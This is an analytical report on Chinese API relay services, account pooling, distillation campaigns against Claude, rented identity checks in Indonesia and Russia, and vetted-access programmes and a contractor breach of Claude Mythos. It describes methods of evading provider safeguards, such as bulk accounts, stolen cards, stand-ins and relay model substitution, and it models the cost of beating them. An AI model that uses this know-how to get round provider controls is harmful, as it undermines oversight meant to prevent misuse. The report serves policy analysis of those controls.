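North Korean workers needed people to lend them identities because an employer expects to deal with the same person for months. An AI provider mostly deals with an account, which many people can use at once. In China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access to their models, services called relays sell it by sending customers' requests through accounts they control, often for a small fraction of the official price. Most of what we know about this trade dates from 2026, and much of it comes from security companies, which benefit if the problem looks large.

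### From account supplier to customer

Developers usually reach an AI model through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The provider charges by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. A relay offers the same kind of access to customers, who pay in yuan through a Chinese payment app and don't need a foreign bank card or an account with the provider.

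Qian describes a chain with three main stages. At the top, suppliers register accounts in bulk or acquire them from others, and related businesses sell phone codes and payment cards that work abroad. A few specialists study the provider's software to learn when its detection methods have changed. Some agents recruit people to take ID checks in person. In the middle, relay operators combine the accounts into an account pool, rotating them and replacing those the provider closes. The customers at the bottom include developers, companies, and resellers who buy access wholesale and resell it in smaller amounts.

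Parts of this description, including who the customers are and how agents recruit people for ID checks, rest on informal conversations. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) draws on a Chinese forum where operators openly discuss their methods, and its account matches this one on the main points. Lenhard treats the account pool as a separate business that supplies relays, but adds that many operators run both. Qian says that almost nobody runs the whole chain. Both claims can be true, because an operator with a pool and a relay may still buy the accounts from someone else.

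Pools use accounts with AI companies and, according to Lenhard, accounts with other companies' apps that give access to the same models. If an AI company tightens its own sign-up, pools can still reach its models through an app with weaker checks.

The division of labour explains why closing one relay achieves little. The suppliers still have their accounts and methods, and the customers still want access. Qian says suppliers can have a replacement running within hours. Nobody seems to have tested this claim by repeatedly buying access after a wave of closures, as Thomas and colleagues did with Twitter accounts. But starting a relay is clearly easy. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on the profits in reselling tokens, reports that free software lets one person set one up without much capital.

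Relays also close often, for reasons that may be unrelated to AI companies. Wallstreetcn reports that a price war has driven out small operators and that some operators have disappeared with their customers' money. Chinese police have detained at least one operator. According to Qian, relays generally break China's rules on registering AI services, but small ones usually go unpunished, and the risk of punishment rises as the business grows.

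Many sellers make little effort to hide. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who advertise openly and use accounts registered abroad. An occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building told The Information that six of its about 30 tenants were selling access to American models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

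### Why resold access is cheap

Qian found that relays usually charge one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for usage officially priced at $1. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports on a seller who charges 5% to 15% of the official price. Lenhard tracked 49 relays and found even lower prices. The median discount was 97.8% at the cheapest relay and 94.1% at the tenth cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of usage for 425 yuan. That is about 0.13 yuan, or less than two US cents, per dollar of usage, though Lenhard gives the figure as $0.13.

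These are asking prices, and a customer may not receive what the relay advertises. Even so, a relay that paid the official price would lose money on every request at these discounts. Qian and others describe several sources of cheap supply.

Free credit is the simplest method. Qian reports that Anthropic gave new API accounts $5 of credit, which operators collected by registering accounts in bulk. A verification code for an American phone number costs about 26 cents on average in the Cambridge index. If that were the only expense, each dollar of usage would cost about five cents. Email addresses, payment cards and failed attempts raise the cost, but larger promotions leave more room for profit. The seller in ITPro's report relied on offers such as a $100 bonus from a cloud company.

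Operators also share subscriptions. A flat monthly fee makes sense for the provider because many subscribers use much less than their allowance. A relay can use up the rest with other people's requests. Suppose a $200 subscription allows usage that would cost $2,000 at the per-token price. An operator who sold all of it could charge 10% of the official price and still cover the fee. Wallstreetcn describes operators who split each subscription among 20 people.

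Some accounts are cheap because someone else qualified for a discount. Qian lists educational and corporate discounts, along with leftover allowances. Wallstreetcn adds that some employees of large technology companies connect their employer's cheap or unlimited access to a private relay. These employees lend their identities, but they risk their jobs more than their money because the employer pays the bill.

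Relays also get accounts through theft. Accounts that suppliers open with stolen cards cost the relay almost nothing, though Qian says it is hard to verify what share of the supply they make up. Lenhard reports that some operators use an account and then reverse the card payment. Others break into existing accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for logins to AI models, and victims who received fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Rented accounts therefore compete with stolen ones in the market for AI model access, unlike in bank theft.

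A relay also lets customers split the price of getting past an identity check. At the average asking price of $350 for a verified account, 20 people sharing one would pay $17.50 each. When the provider closes the account, the operator has to find another, and the customers may notice only a short interruption. Nobody has published how many accounts in these pools come from willing lenders, and most could come from bulk registration, promotions and theft.

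### Selling the conversations

A relay has to read each request to pass it on, so its operator can keep a copy of everything customers send and receive. Okta, which sells identity-management software, warns that operators could leak or sell this material. Records of programming work would be particularly useful for training another model, because they contain real problems, the original model's attempts to solve them and signs of which solutions worked.

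Several Chinese developers have said that the real profit comes from selling these logs and that cheap access is mainly a way to attract customers. That would help explain the lowest prices. But Qian says no one has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, or who buys them. Collections of Claude's answers circulate publicly without a clear source. They could have come from relays or from anyone who saved the answers from their own account.

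Customers may also save less than it seems. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. When a relay moves a customer to another account, the customer can lose this discount and pay the full rate for the same text again. Qian notes that operators may also inflate usage deliberately, but that outsiders can hardly tell which is happening.

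### Counting relay servers

The largest count comes from Team Cymru, a security company that studies internet traffic. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China...*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and that the count later passed 80,000. The trade may not have grown this quickly, because a longer search will find more servers even if nobody sets up a new one.

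The number of servers is also not the number of businesses, because one operator can run many servers and companies use similar software for ordinary purposes, such as controlling their staff's spending on AI. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, reports that Team Cymru analysed a sample of 100 servers and found them passing traffic, mostly from China, to Western AI services. Some groups of servers were used to get around regional bans, while others appeared to be used to copy models. This is good evidence that many of the servers belong to this trade, but it doesn't establish what all 80,000 were doing. Some Chinese developers also run relays only for themselves, to keep their conversations away from commercial operators.

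The scan could also have missed a large part of the market. Of the first 10,867 relays, 10,809 ran one of two closely related programs. Almost every relay Lenhard examined used two other programs, as did most of the 17 services in an academic study. The scan may have been better at recognising some programs than others, or the programs may do different jobs, with one pair managing the accounts and the other selling access to customers.

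The servers were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so roughly nine in ten would remain even if the largest host removed every relay. The supply of software is more concentrated, but the programs are free and anyone can copy them. The project behind the more common program listed 26 commercial sponsors. Of these, fifteen sold access through relays, seven sold connections that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes, and two sold AI accounts. These sponsors are further evidence that different businesses supply each part of the trade.

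Team Cymru also measured traffic through one group of 304 relays in the United States. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days and downloaded more than seven. That is roughly 440 megabytes of uploads per address per day, far more than one person could type. Some addresses probably belonged to companies or resellers with many users, and others were probably used by software that sends large files with each request.

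Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru says this could be consistent with large-scale automated use, but it couldn't see the prompts or answers, so it couldn't confirm that anyone was copying the model. Programming tools would also produce this pattern, because they often resend long files and conversations to get a short answer. Someone copying a model's explanations would want long answers, but someone using the model to grade another model's work would send a lot of text and receive only a score.

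### The distillation campaigns

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but the leading American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Developers distilling a competitor's model need a very large number of answers, so they are typical bulk users.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, but Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400.

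Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. These would be strong links, but Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and in the announcement it defended limits on exporting advanced chips to China.

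A bulk user with enough accounts can adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing among DeepSeek's accounts. Shared traces like these can expose a whole group of accounts at once, as in the cost model. Moonshot's mixture of account types made its campaign harder to recognise.

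In one case, a single network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so we can't count all 20,000 as belonging to an AI company. Anthropic also doesn't say how far these accounts overlap with the 24,000. It does say that the labs used commercial services that resell access. This is close to Qian's own description of relays, although Qian complains that American writing on distillation treats them as something a few Chinese labs designed for the purpose.

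The US government has made similar accusations. A White House memo in April 2026 warned that Chinese organisations were using tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, according to Qian. In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about large-scale campaigns. It named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026).

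Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). That description is fair, but it doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Reuters' sources also disagree about how much the copying matters. One US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

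Google (2026) reported in February that it had seen and countered frequent attempts by private companies "all over the world" to copy models. Reports that focus on China may therefore understate the total demand for bulk accounts.

### Do customers get the model they paid for?

A relay's customer has to trust that the answer came from the model the relay named. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic test of whether it does. The team, based mainly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, looked for services that sold access through their own accounts, got around regional restrictions and didn't disclose how they reached the models.

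The researchers started with the published code of papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used models through an API, 21 used at least one such service. The researchers then searched other code for the same services and eventually found 17, which 187 academic papers had used. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the services. Four services had closed by the time the paper was finished.

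Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 relays, between September and December 2025. They chose popular services that offered eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, giving 24 combinations of service and model. They sent the same questions to the relays and the official APIs, and repeated each test three times. They also used fingerprinting, which involves comparing a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models.

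Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the fingerprint test, and another three gave answers noticeably different from the official model's. In a trial where the team knew which model was answering, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. If it was as accurate on the real relays, fewer than one of the eleven failures would be a false alarm, on average.

The method is less reliable at identifying what replaced the missing model. At two services, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled a small open model with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, where such a small model would probably have done much worse. Perhaps the services used a stronger substitute that wasn't in the team's comparison set, or sent only some requests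 to GPT-5.

The largest drop in quality came from a model that passed the fingerprint test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but about 37% through the relays. On a legal reasoning test, its scores were 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the relays. The team tested only three relays, and the fingerprints suggest that all three were supplying the right model, although Qian cites the medical result as evidence of widespread model swapping across 17 relays. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays limited the model's reasoning to save money. If so, checking a model's identity isn't enough to show that customers are getting its full abilities.

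Other results were much better. One service's average score on science and mathematics questions was only 2.6 points below the official one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the fingerprint test at all three services. A higher price didn't predict better quality, though 24 combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. In the examples where the team gives prices, the relays charged at least the official rate. The relays in Lenhard's list charge a few per cent of the official rate, so they may substitute weaker models more often. The audit included no Claude models, which are the main product in Qian's study.

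Model substitution is a particular problem for anyone who wants help with something dangerous. Answers were most noticeably weak on difficult reasoning tasks. At one relay, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official version on a mathematics competition. An expert could test the relay on problems with known answers, but someone who needs the model because they lack expertise may not recognise a plausible mistake. They would also reveal their plans to an operator who can read, keep and possibly sell the conversation.

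The relays didn't consistently make models more likely to help with harmful requests either. Zhang and colleagues sent such requests in disguised forms and had another model score how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. With one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API but about 0.67 through the relays. With another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through one relay and 0.02 through the official API, both very low. A lower score may mean that the relay's model refused more often or gave less useful answers.

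### Who uses relays and what they can reach

Qian describes a broad market of students, professors, programmers and hobbyists who want models that are unavailable or expensive in China. The academic papers in the CISPA study support this, since the researchers who wrote them had ordinary reasons to use AI and mostly worked in places with restricted access. Okta found signs that many users of the discounted services were in China, including Chinese email addresses and VPN providers popular there. Wallstreetcn reports that a well-known entrepreneur launched a relay on 1 May and claimed 1.7 million registered users within a week. That figure can't be used to count people evading a restriction, because it comes from the founder and the relay also sells Chinese models.

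Most customers are probably ordinary developers and other people looking for cheaper access, although nobody has surveyed a representative sample. They may not account for most of the traffic, because one company that sends 13 million requests can generate more than thousands of people who use a relay to fix their code.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group with links to China that has attacked governments in South and Southeast Asia and pooled accounts from several AI companies. Another Chinese-linked group tried to use software that registers premium accounts automatically. Besides a low price, a pool gives hackers a way to separate their requests from their identities and keep their access when one account is closed.

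Pooling an account doesn't give it new permissions. If a relay passes a request to the real model through an ordinary account, the model's usual refusals and the provider's monitoring still apply. The offers that ITPro and Lenhard describe are for general models that people in supported countries can buy openly. Customers use them to get around the regional ban and the limits on each account. To sell a model from a vetted-access programme, the operator would need an account that the provider had approved for it.

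Nobody appears to have documented a relay selling access to a model with fewer restrictions. The closest evidence is Anthropic's statement that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, startups and security researchers. Anthropic has since strengthened its checks on all three. It doesn't say whether any of the accounts gave such access, and someone could have used the security research route to get ordinary access.

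Restricted access is also unlikely to appear on public price lists, because an approved account would be hard to replace and sending thousands of strangers' requests through it would make it easier to detect. Its holder would have good reason to sell it privately to one buyer or use it secretly.

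## Identity checks on AI models and the people paid to pass them

A relay can resell access to anything an ordinary account can use. An AI company can make this harder by asking account holders to prove who they are, or by reserving its least restricted models for approved customers. Anthropic does both, and OpenAI runs a vetted-access programme for cybersecurity with room for thousands of people. The first reports of people being paid to take Anthropic's identity check appeared in November 2026.

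### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic says it may ask users for a photo ID, and sometimes a selfie, when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Persona accepts only original government documents, not photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs or student cards. The check usually takes less than five minutes, and users can try again if their photo is blurred.

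The effect of a selective check on a bulk user depends on which accounts Anthropic selects. If Anthropic asks a random 5% of all accounts for identification, a relay operator with 100 accounts can abandon about five and keep using the rest. If it instead picks out suspicious accounts and finds 80 of the operator's 100, the operator has to replace them or find 80 people to verify them. Anthropic has not explained how it chooses which accounts to check.

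A verified user must also be in a supported country. According to *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* (Antipov, 2026), regional rules that took effect on 12 November 2026 allow people to use Anthropic's products only in the countries it lists. The list omits Russia, mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Anyone who uses the products while in an unsupported region breaks the rules, whatever passport they hold. Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to share a login or let someone else use their account, and make the account holder responsible for what happens on it.

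An identity document is poor evidence that someone is following a location rule, because a passport shows citizenship and its holder may live anywhere. Anthropic therefore needs other evidence of where a user is, such as an IP address, which a VPN can disguise.

### OpenAI's programme for security work

AI models often refuse security requests because the same answer could help a defender or an attacker. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved users models that refuse less often (AInauten News, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it added tiers and announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

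The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI offers two tiers, Blue and Red, and requires separate approval for its newest specialised model:

| Access | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on stronger general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
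| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that OpenAI approves for this model | A newer specialised model |

Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. Since 1 October 2026 they have also needed a physical security key, a small device used to log in. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret nobody can copy off the device. A user who stops meeting the security requirements can lose approval and must then verify their identity again and reapply.

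An owner can still hand over the key, although that is less convenient than sending someone a password. Approved researchers also have a reason not to lend their access, because they need it for their work and OpenAI can withdraw it.

For an organisation, an administrator applies, OpenAI reviews the organisation, and the organisation decides which of its employees get access. OpenAI may verify the organisation as a whole instead of checking each person's ID, so the people who use OpenAI's least restricted models may never have shown it an identity document. An individual applying for the weaker tier has to show one.

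When an organisation's software uses these models through the API, the permission belongs to an approved project. OpenAI can tell which project sent a request but may have to rely on the customer to identify the person behind it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires API requests to come from an approved internet address, which makes a stolen login less useful elsewhere.

OpenAI asks applicants about their security capabilities and the work they plan to do, which should make it harder for a shell company to get approved. Approved customers may not resell access, pass outsiders' requests through it or build it into products for their own customers. A relay would clearly break these rules, but OpenAI would still have to detect it.

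OpenAI also found a technical fault in its identity verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply. It is unclear whether the fault let in anyone OpenAI should have refused.

Anthropic has given far fewer customers access to its own security model, Claude Mythos. About 40 organisations had access to a preview in April 2026, according to Axios. OpenAI has argued against limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", because attackers will use whatever tools they can get while many defenders go without. But each additional approved user could also lend their access to someone else. *BioTIER* raises the same concern about giving biology researchers wider access.

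### Paid stand-ins in Indonesia

The story that brokers were paying Indonesian villagers to verify Claude accounts began with a viral post on RedNote, a Chinese social network. The poster claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra and to have offered villagers cash to take the identity check in person, intending to resell the accounts. Antipov, who cites the Indonesian outlet Tirto.id for this story, says nobody has independently confirmed any sales connected with the post.

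A similar story had reached X by 8 November. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), a blog post from the next day, notes that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed it. On X it appeared alongside a claim that people had signed up poor villagers for a stock-trading app, sold the free shares worth 100,000 rupiah that each new user received, and given the villagers rice. That claim is also unconfirmed, but it closely resembles the better-documented schemes in which agents paid people to enrol with World and kept their sign-up tokens.

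The evidence that sellers are advertising such accounts is somewhat better. Antipov reports that the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found Claude accounts registered to Indonesians on offer for 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $49 to $336 at 14 US cents to the yuan), depending on the subscription plan. These advertisements don't show that the accounts worked, that anyone bought them, or that the people named on them had agreed.

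The lowest price, $49, is probably the best guide to how much the identity adds, because the more expensive accounts may include a costlier subscription. $49 is more than the $30 that buyers reportedly paid for a World ID, but much less than the $350 average asking price for accounts that had passed full checks at a range of companies. The sellers gave no guarantee against closure, and nobody has measured how long these accounts last. A $49 account would cost about $4 a month if it lasted a year, but more than $200 a month if the buyer had to replace it every week.

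Forged documents are the obvious alternative to paying a real person. Users of Chinese-language forums criticise the quality of AI-generated fakes and warn that the services producing them may be collecting customers' photos. If these fakes often fail, that would help explain the interest in paying real people, but a few forum complaints are weak evidence of how often they fail.

### Migrant workers in Russia

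In the arrangement reported in Russia, by contrast, customers already have accounts and pay a broker to find someone who will pass the identity check. The Telegram channel Baza reported it first, according to Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026). Brokers charged 4,000 to 5,000 roubles (about $50 to $63 at 80 roubles to the dollar). They recruited citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan at building sites and other workplaces and paid them a small fee.

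Antipov gives the same prices and nationalities, and adds that it is not known how many customers there are or how much of the price the workers receive. Neither article describes a test purchase or an interview with a worker, so the two add little independent support to Baza's account. Life.ru also receives funding from Russia's digital ministry.

The story is still plausible. Russian users began to face widespread checks in October, which gave them a sudden reason to look for help, and all three of the workers' home countries are on Anthropic's list. The price is also close to that of the cheapest Indonesian account, but both are asking prices, so their similarity does not confirm that anyone paid them.

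In both stories, brokers look for people who need cash and probably have little use for a Claude account. Lending their identity could cause these people trouble later. Persona holds their identity document and perhaps an image of their face, and Anthropic's terms make the account holder responsible for requests that a stranger makes through the account.

A second request for a selfie would be a problem for both kinds of customer, because the villager may live hundreds of kilometres from the broker and the worker may have moved to another building site. It is unclear whether Anthropic repeats its check. In September Persona introduced a way to re-examine completed checks that look suspicious, but Antipov says it is not known whether Anthropic uses it.

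Even if a stand-in with a Tajik passport passes the identity check, Anthropic can close the account of a Russian customer in Moscow solely because the city is not a supported location. If Anthropic combines the check with good evidence of location, the customer may have paid 5,000 roubles for an account that closes soon afterwards.

### Bans after showing a Russian passport

In late October 2026, Russian users complained that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded their passports. Some of them lived in countries where Claude is available. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand on a four-year visa who lost a paid account two days after Anthropic charged for it. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. Anthropic told one of them that its systems had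 detected "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had confirmed the finding, but did not say what the violation was.

These complaints suggest that Anthropic uses verification to remove users as well as to admit them. They are weaker evidence that these users were removed because of their nationality. Anthropic's policy lists supported regions and does not mention citizenship. The company had not commented when Meduza published its article. Some of the users may have opened their accounts in Russia and moved later, and Anthropic gives "account creation from an unsupported location" as one possible reason for a ban after verification. Others may have used a VPN that made them appear to be elsewhere.

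Some users with Chinese passports passed the check, although China is not a supported country either, so Anthropic probably does not simply reject all passports from unsupported countries. Antipov reports that Anthropic was also checking users who were not Russian and that there is no proof of a campaign against Russians.

The complaints can't show how many bans were wrong, because people who passed had little reason to post and some who complained may have broken a rule without mentioning it. Still, if Anthropic does treat a Russian passport as strong evidence that the user is in Russia, it will exclude a Russian in New Zealand who is following the rules, and may admit a customer in Moscow who has paid an Uzbek worker to pass the check.

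The customer in Moscow can pay for another stand-in, but the emigrant who wants to follow the rules can only appeal. One user told Meduza's sources in a post on X that an appeal had not restored the account.

### The order to exclude foreign nationals

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted access to two AI models based on users' nationality. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce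 Department had sent the order (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including American users, although the order was aimed at foreigners. The order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic's existing identity checks would not have identified every foreign national, because it had not checked everyone and it accepts driving licences, which usually don't establish citizenship. A passport would not always have been enough either. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order's definition of "foreign national" leaves out lawful US residents. Two people with French passports could therefore have had different rights to use the model, and Anthropic would have needed evidence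 of their residence status to tell them apart.

Business customers would have had to make the same distinction among their staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need controls wherever they had built the model into internal tools or automated agents, because a foreign employee could reach the model through them. Anthropic could not have applied those controls alone, since it does not know who uses a customer's internal software.

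The Commerce Department had often sent similar letters telling chip exporters they needed a licence to deal with particular companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. An exporter can check a buyer against a short list of names before shipping, whereas Anthropic had to exclude most of the world's population from a service that, by the company's account, reached hundreds of millions of people.

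The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review argues that someone who sends a prompt to Fable sees only the answer, not the model's code or the numbers that make it work. Regulators have treated cloud computing as a service for similar reasons. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

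The order came because Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says weaker models, including its competitors', could find the same software flaws. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), and Fable returned the next day.

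The episode shows that an immediate nationality rule can amount to a complete ban when a provider has not collected the information needed to apply it. It is much weaker evidence about a rule with several months' notice. With that notice, Anthropic could have asked its users for passports and residence documents, although many Americans would have lost access because they lacked a suitable document or did not want to provide one. Approving whole organisations was quicker, but it leaves each organisation to control which of its staff and contractors use the model.

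Even if Anthropic had collected every user's passport, a foreign user could have paid an American to verify an account, as North Korean workers did to get jobs. An order that covers everyone outside the country gives brokers far more potential customers than one that covers a few named companies.

### Access through a contractor

A vetted-access programme depends on everyone who can log in, including staff and contractors who never applied for access themselves. There is one well-documented case in which outsiders reached a restricted model through such a person. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had been using it regularly.

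The group that breached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they used information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI startup. Fortune (2026) also says the contractor's role was only part of how they got in.

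The evidence is much stronger than for the Indonesian and Russian stories, because Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no indication of activity beyond those systems.

This was not clearly identity rental, because the reports don't mention payment or establish whether the contractor's employee willingly gave the others access. But because the employee belonged to the group, it looks more like sharing than theft by a stranger. A stricter passport check would have made no difference if the employee was who they claimed to be. Only about 40 organisations were due to get the preview, but a larger number of people could share access, including contractors as well as the partners' own staff.

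The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks and not for cyberattacks, so monitoring for dangerous requests would have turned up little. The case became public because someone spoke to a journalist. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before then.

In September 2026, Liputan6's *Claude Bantu Hacker Bobol OpenAI, Rahasia Dapur ChatGPT Jebol* described a hacker who had used Claude to break into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account. The employee had not lent the account, and it is unclear whether the hacker reached a restricted model, but the case shows that employees' accounts are targets too.

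No case of an approved Daybreak user lending or selling access appears to be public. This makes very widespread abuse less likely, but it doesn't rule out a modest amount. If 15 approved users had shared their accounts, and each case had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would still be about a one in five chance that none had. The chance of a case becoming public may be lower than one in ten, because both parties have reasons to keep quiet and a company may deal with the case privately. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many approvals it has withdrawn for sharing and how it discovered the sharing.

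## What the evidence predicts for controls on dangerous capabilities

There is no public case of an approved user renting out access to a restricted AI model, so a forecast has to rely on evidence from the markets in phone lines, bank accounts, courier app accounts and ordinary Claude accounts. Those markets are a good guide to people who need many accounts, but a much worse one to the few users who could do the most harm.

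### How far the evidence carries over

AI companies enrol customers remotely, using the same kinds of software as banks and crypto exchanges. This software accepts people who lend their identities and complete the check themselves. Renting an identity also appears to be cheap, and whoever controls an account can resell its use to many people, as relays do. So there is little reason to expect AI companies to keep rented identities out of ordinary accounts any better than exchanges have.

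An AI provider can read each request before answering it, whereas a phone company does not listen to an extortionist's calls, and a bank sees the amount of a transfer but often not its purpose. The provider can therefore refuse a dangerous request no matter whose name is on the account, a defence that a SIM register lacks. But a request doesn't always reveal its purpose, and the company that made the model may not see the request at all. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their prompts or the answers with the companies that made the models. Anthropic may therefore be unable to see misuse of Claude through Amazon's service, though Amazon can look for it.

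Vetted groups are small, so they contain few potential lenders. If one person in 1,100 would lend, as in the illustration based on the Irish poll, a programme with 5,000 approved users would contain four or five lenders, and probably fewer, because security professionals would be risking their careers. A broker would also have trouble finding them. If one professional in 20 would report the offer, a broker who approached people at random would provoke about 55 reports for each lender found. Friends of an approved user don't have to search this way. The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos already had a contractor's employee in their group.

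Users of AI models also have nothing to cash out, so they don't need a money mule. Late detection helps the provider less than it helps a bank, because the provider can't take back its answers.

The largest difference between dangerous capabilities and spam or gaming is that one success may be enough to cause the harm. Most of the studies measured averages, such as the share of accounts that Twitter suspended or the hours that teenagers played. Averages are the right measure for spam and gaming, but they are much less useful for predicting a harm that needs only one person to get through. If a control stops 99% of attempts and 100 people each try once, independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

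### What each kind of user would pay

Sellers ask about $50 for a Claude account that has passed an identity check, and about $350 on average for such accounts across a range of companies. Nobody has measured how long these accounts last, so suppose that each day the provider has a 10% chance of closing any given account. A bulk user who keeps 1,000 accounts running for 100 days needs the first 1,000 and about 10,000 replacements. A one-time user who works for three days needs 1.3 accounts on average. The table shows what each user would pay at this and other closure rates.

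| Daily chance of closure | Accounts for the bulk user | Bulk user's cost | One-time user's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | $0.1 million to $0.7 million | $52 to $361 |
| 10% | 11,000 | $0.55 million to $3.9 million | $65 to $455 |
| 20% | 21,000 | $1.1 million to $7.4 million | $80 to $560 |
| 50% | 51,000 | $2.6 million to $17.9 million | $125 to $875 |

Raising the closure rate from 1% to 50% multiplies the bulk user's bill by more than 25 and the one-time user's by about 2.4. The bulk user's bill rises more because replacement accounts make up a larger share of it: ten-elevenths at the 10% closure rate, compared with less than a quarter of the one-time user's. To raise the one-time user's expected bill to $10,000 through closures alone, a provider would have to close each $350 account after about two and a half hours on average, and by then the user might have the answer. The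 real gap between the two users is probably wider, because providers close more of the accounts that are heavily used or linked to each other.

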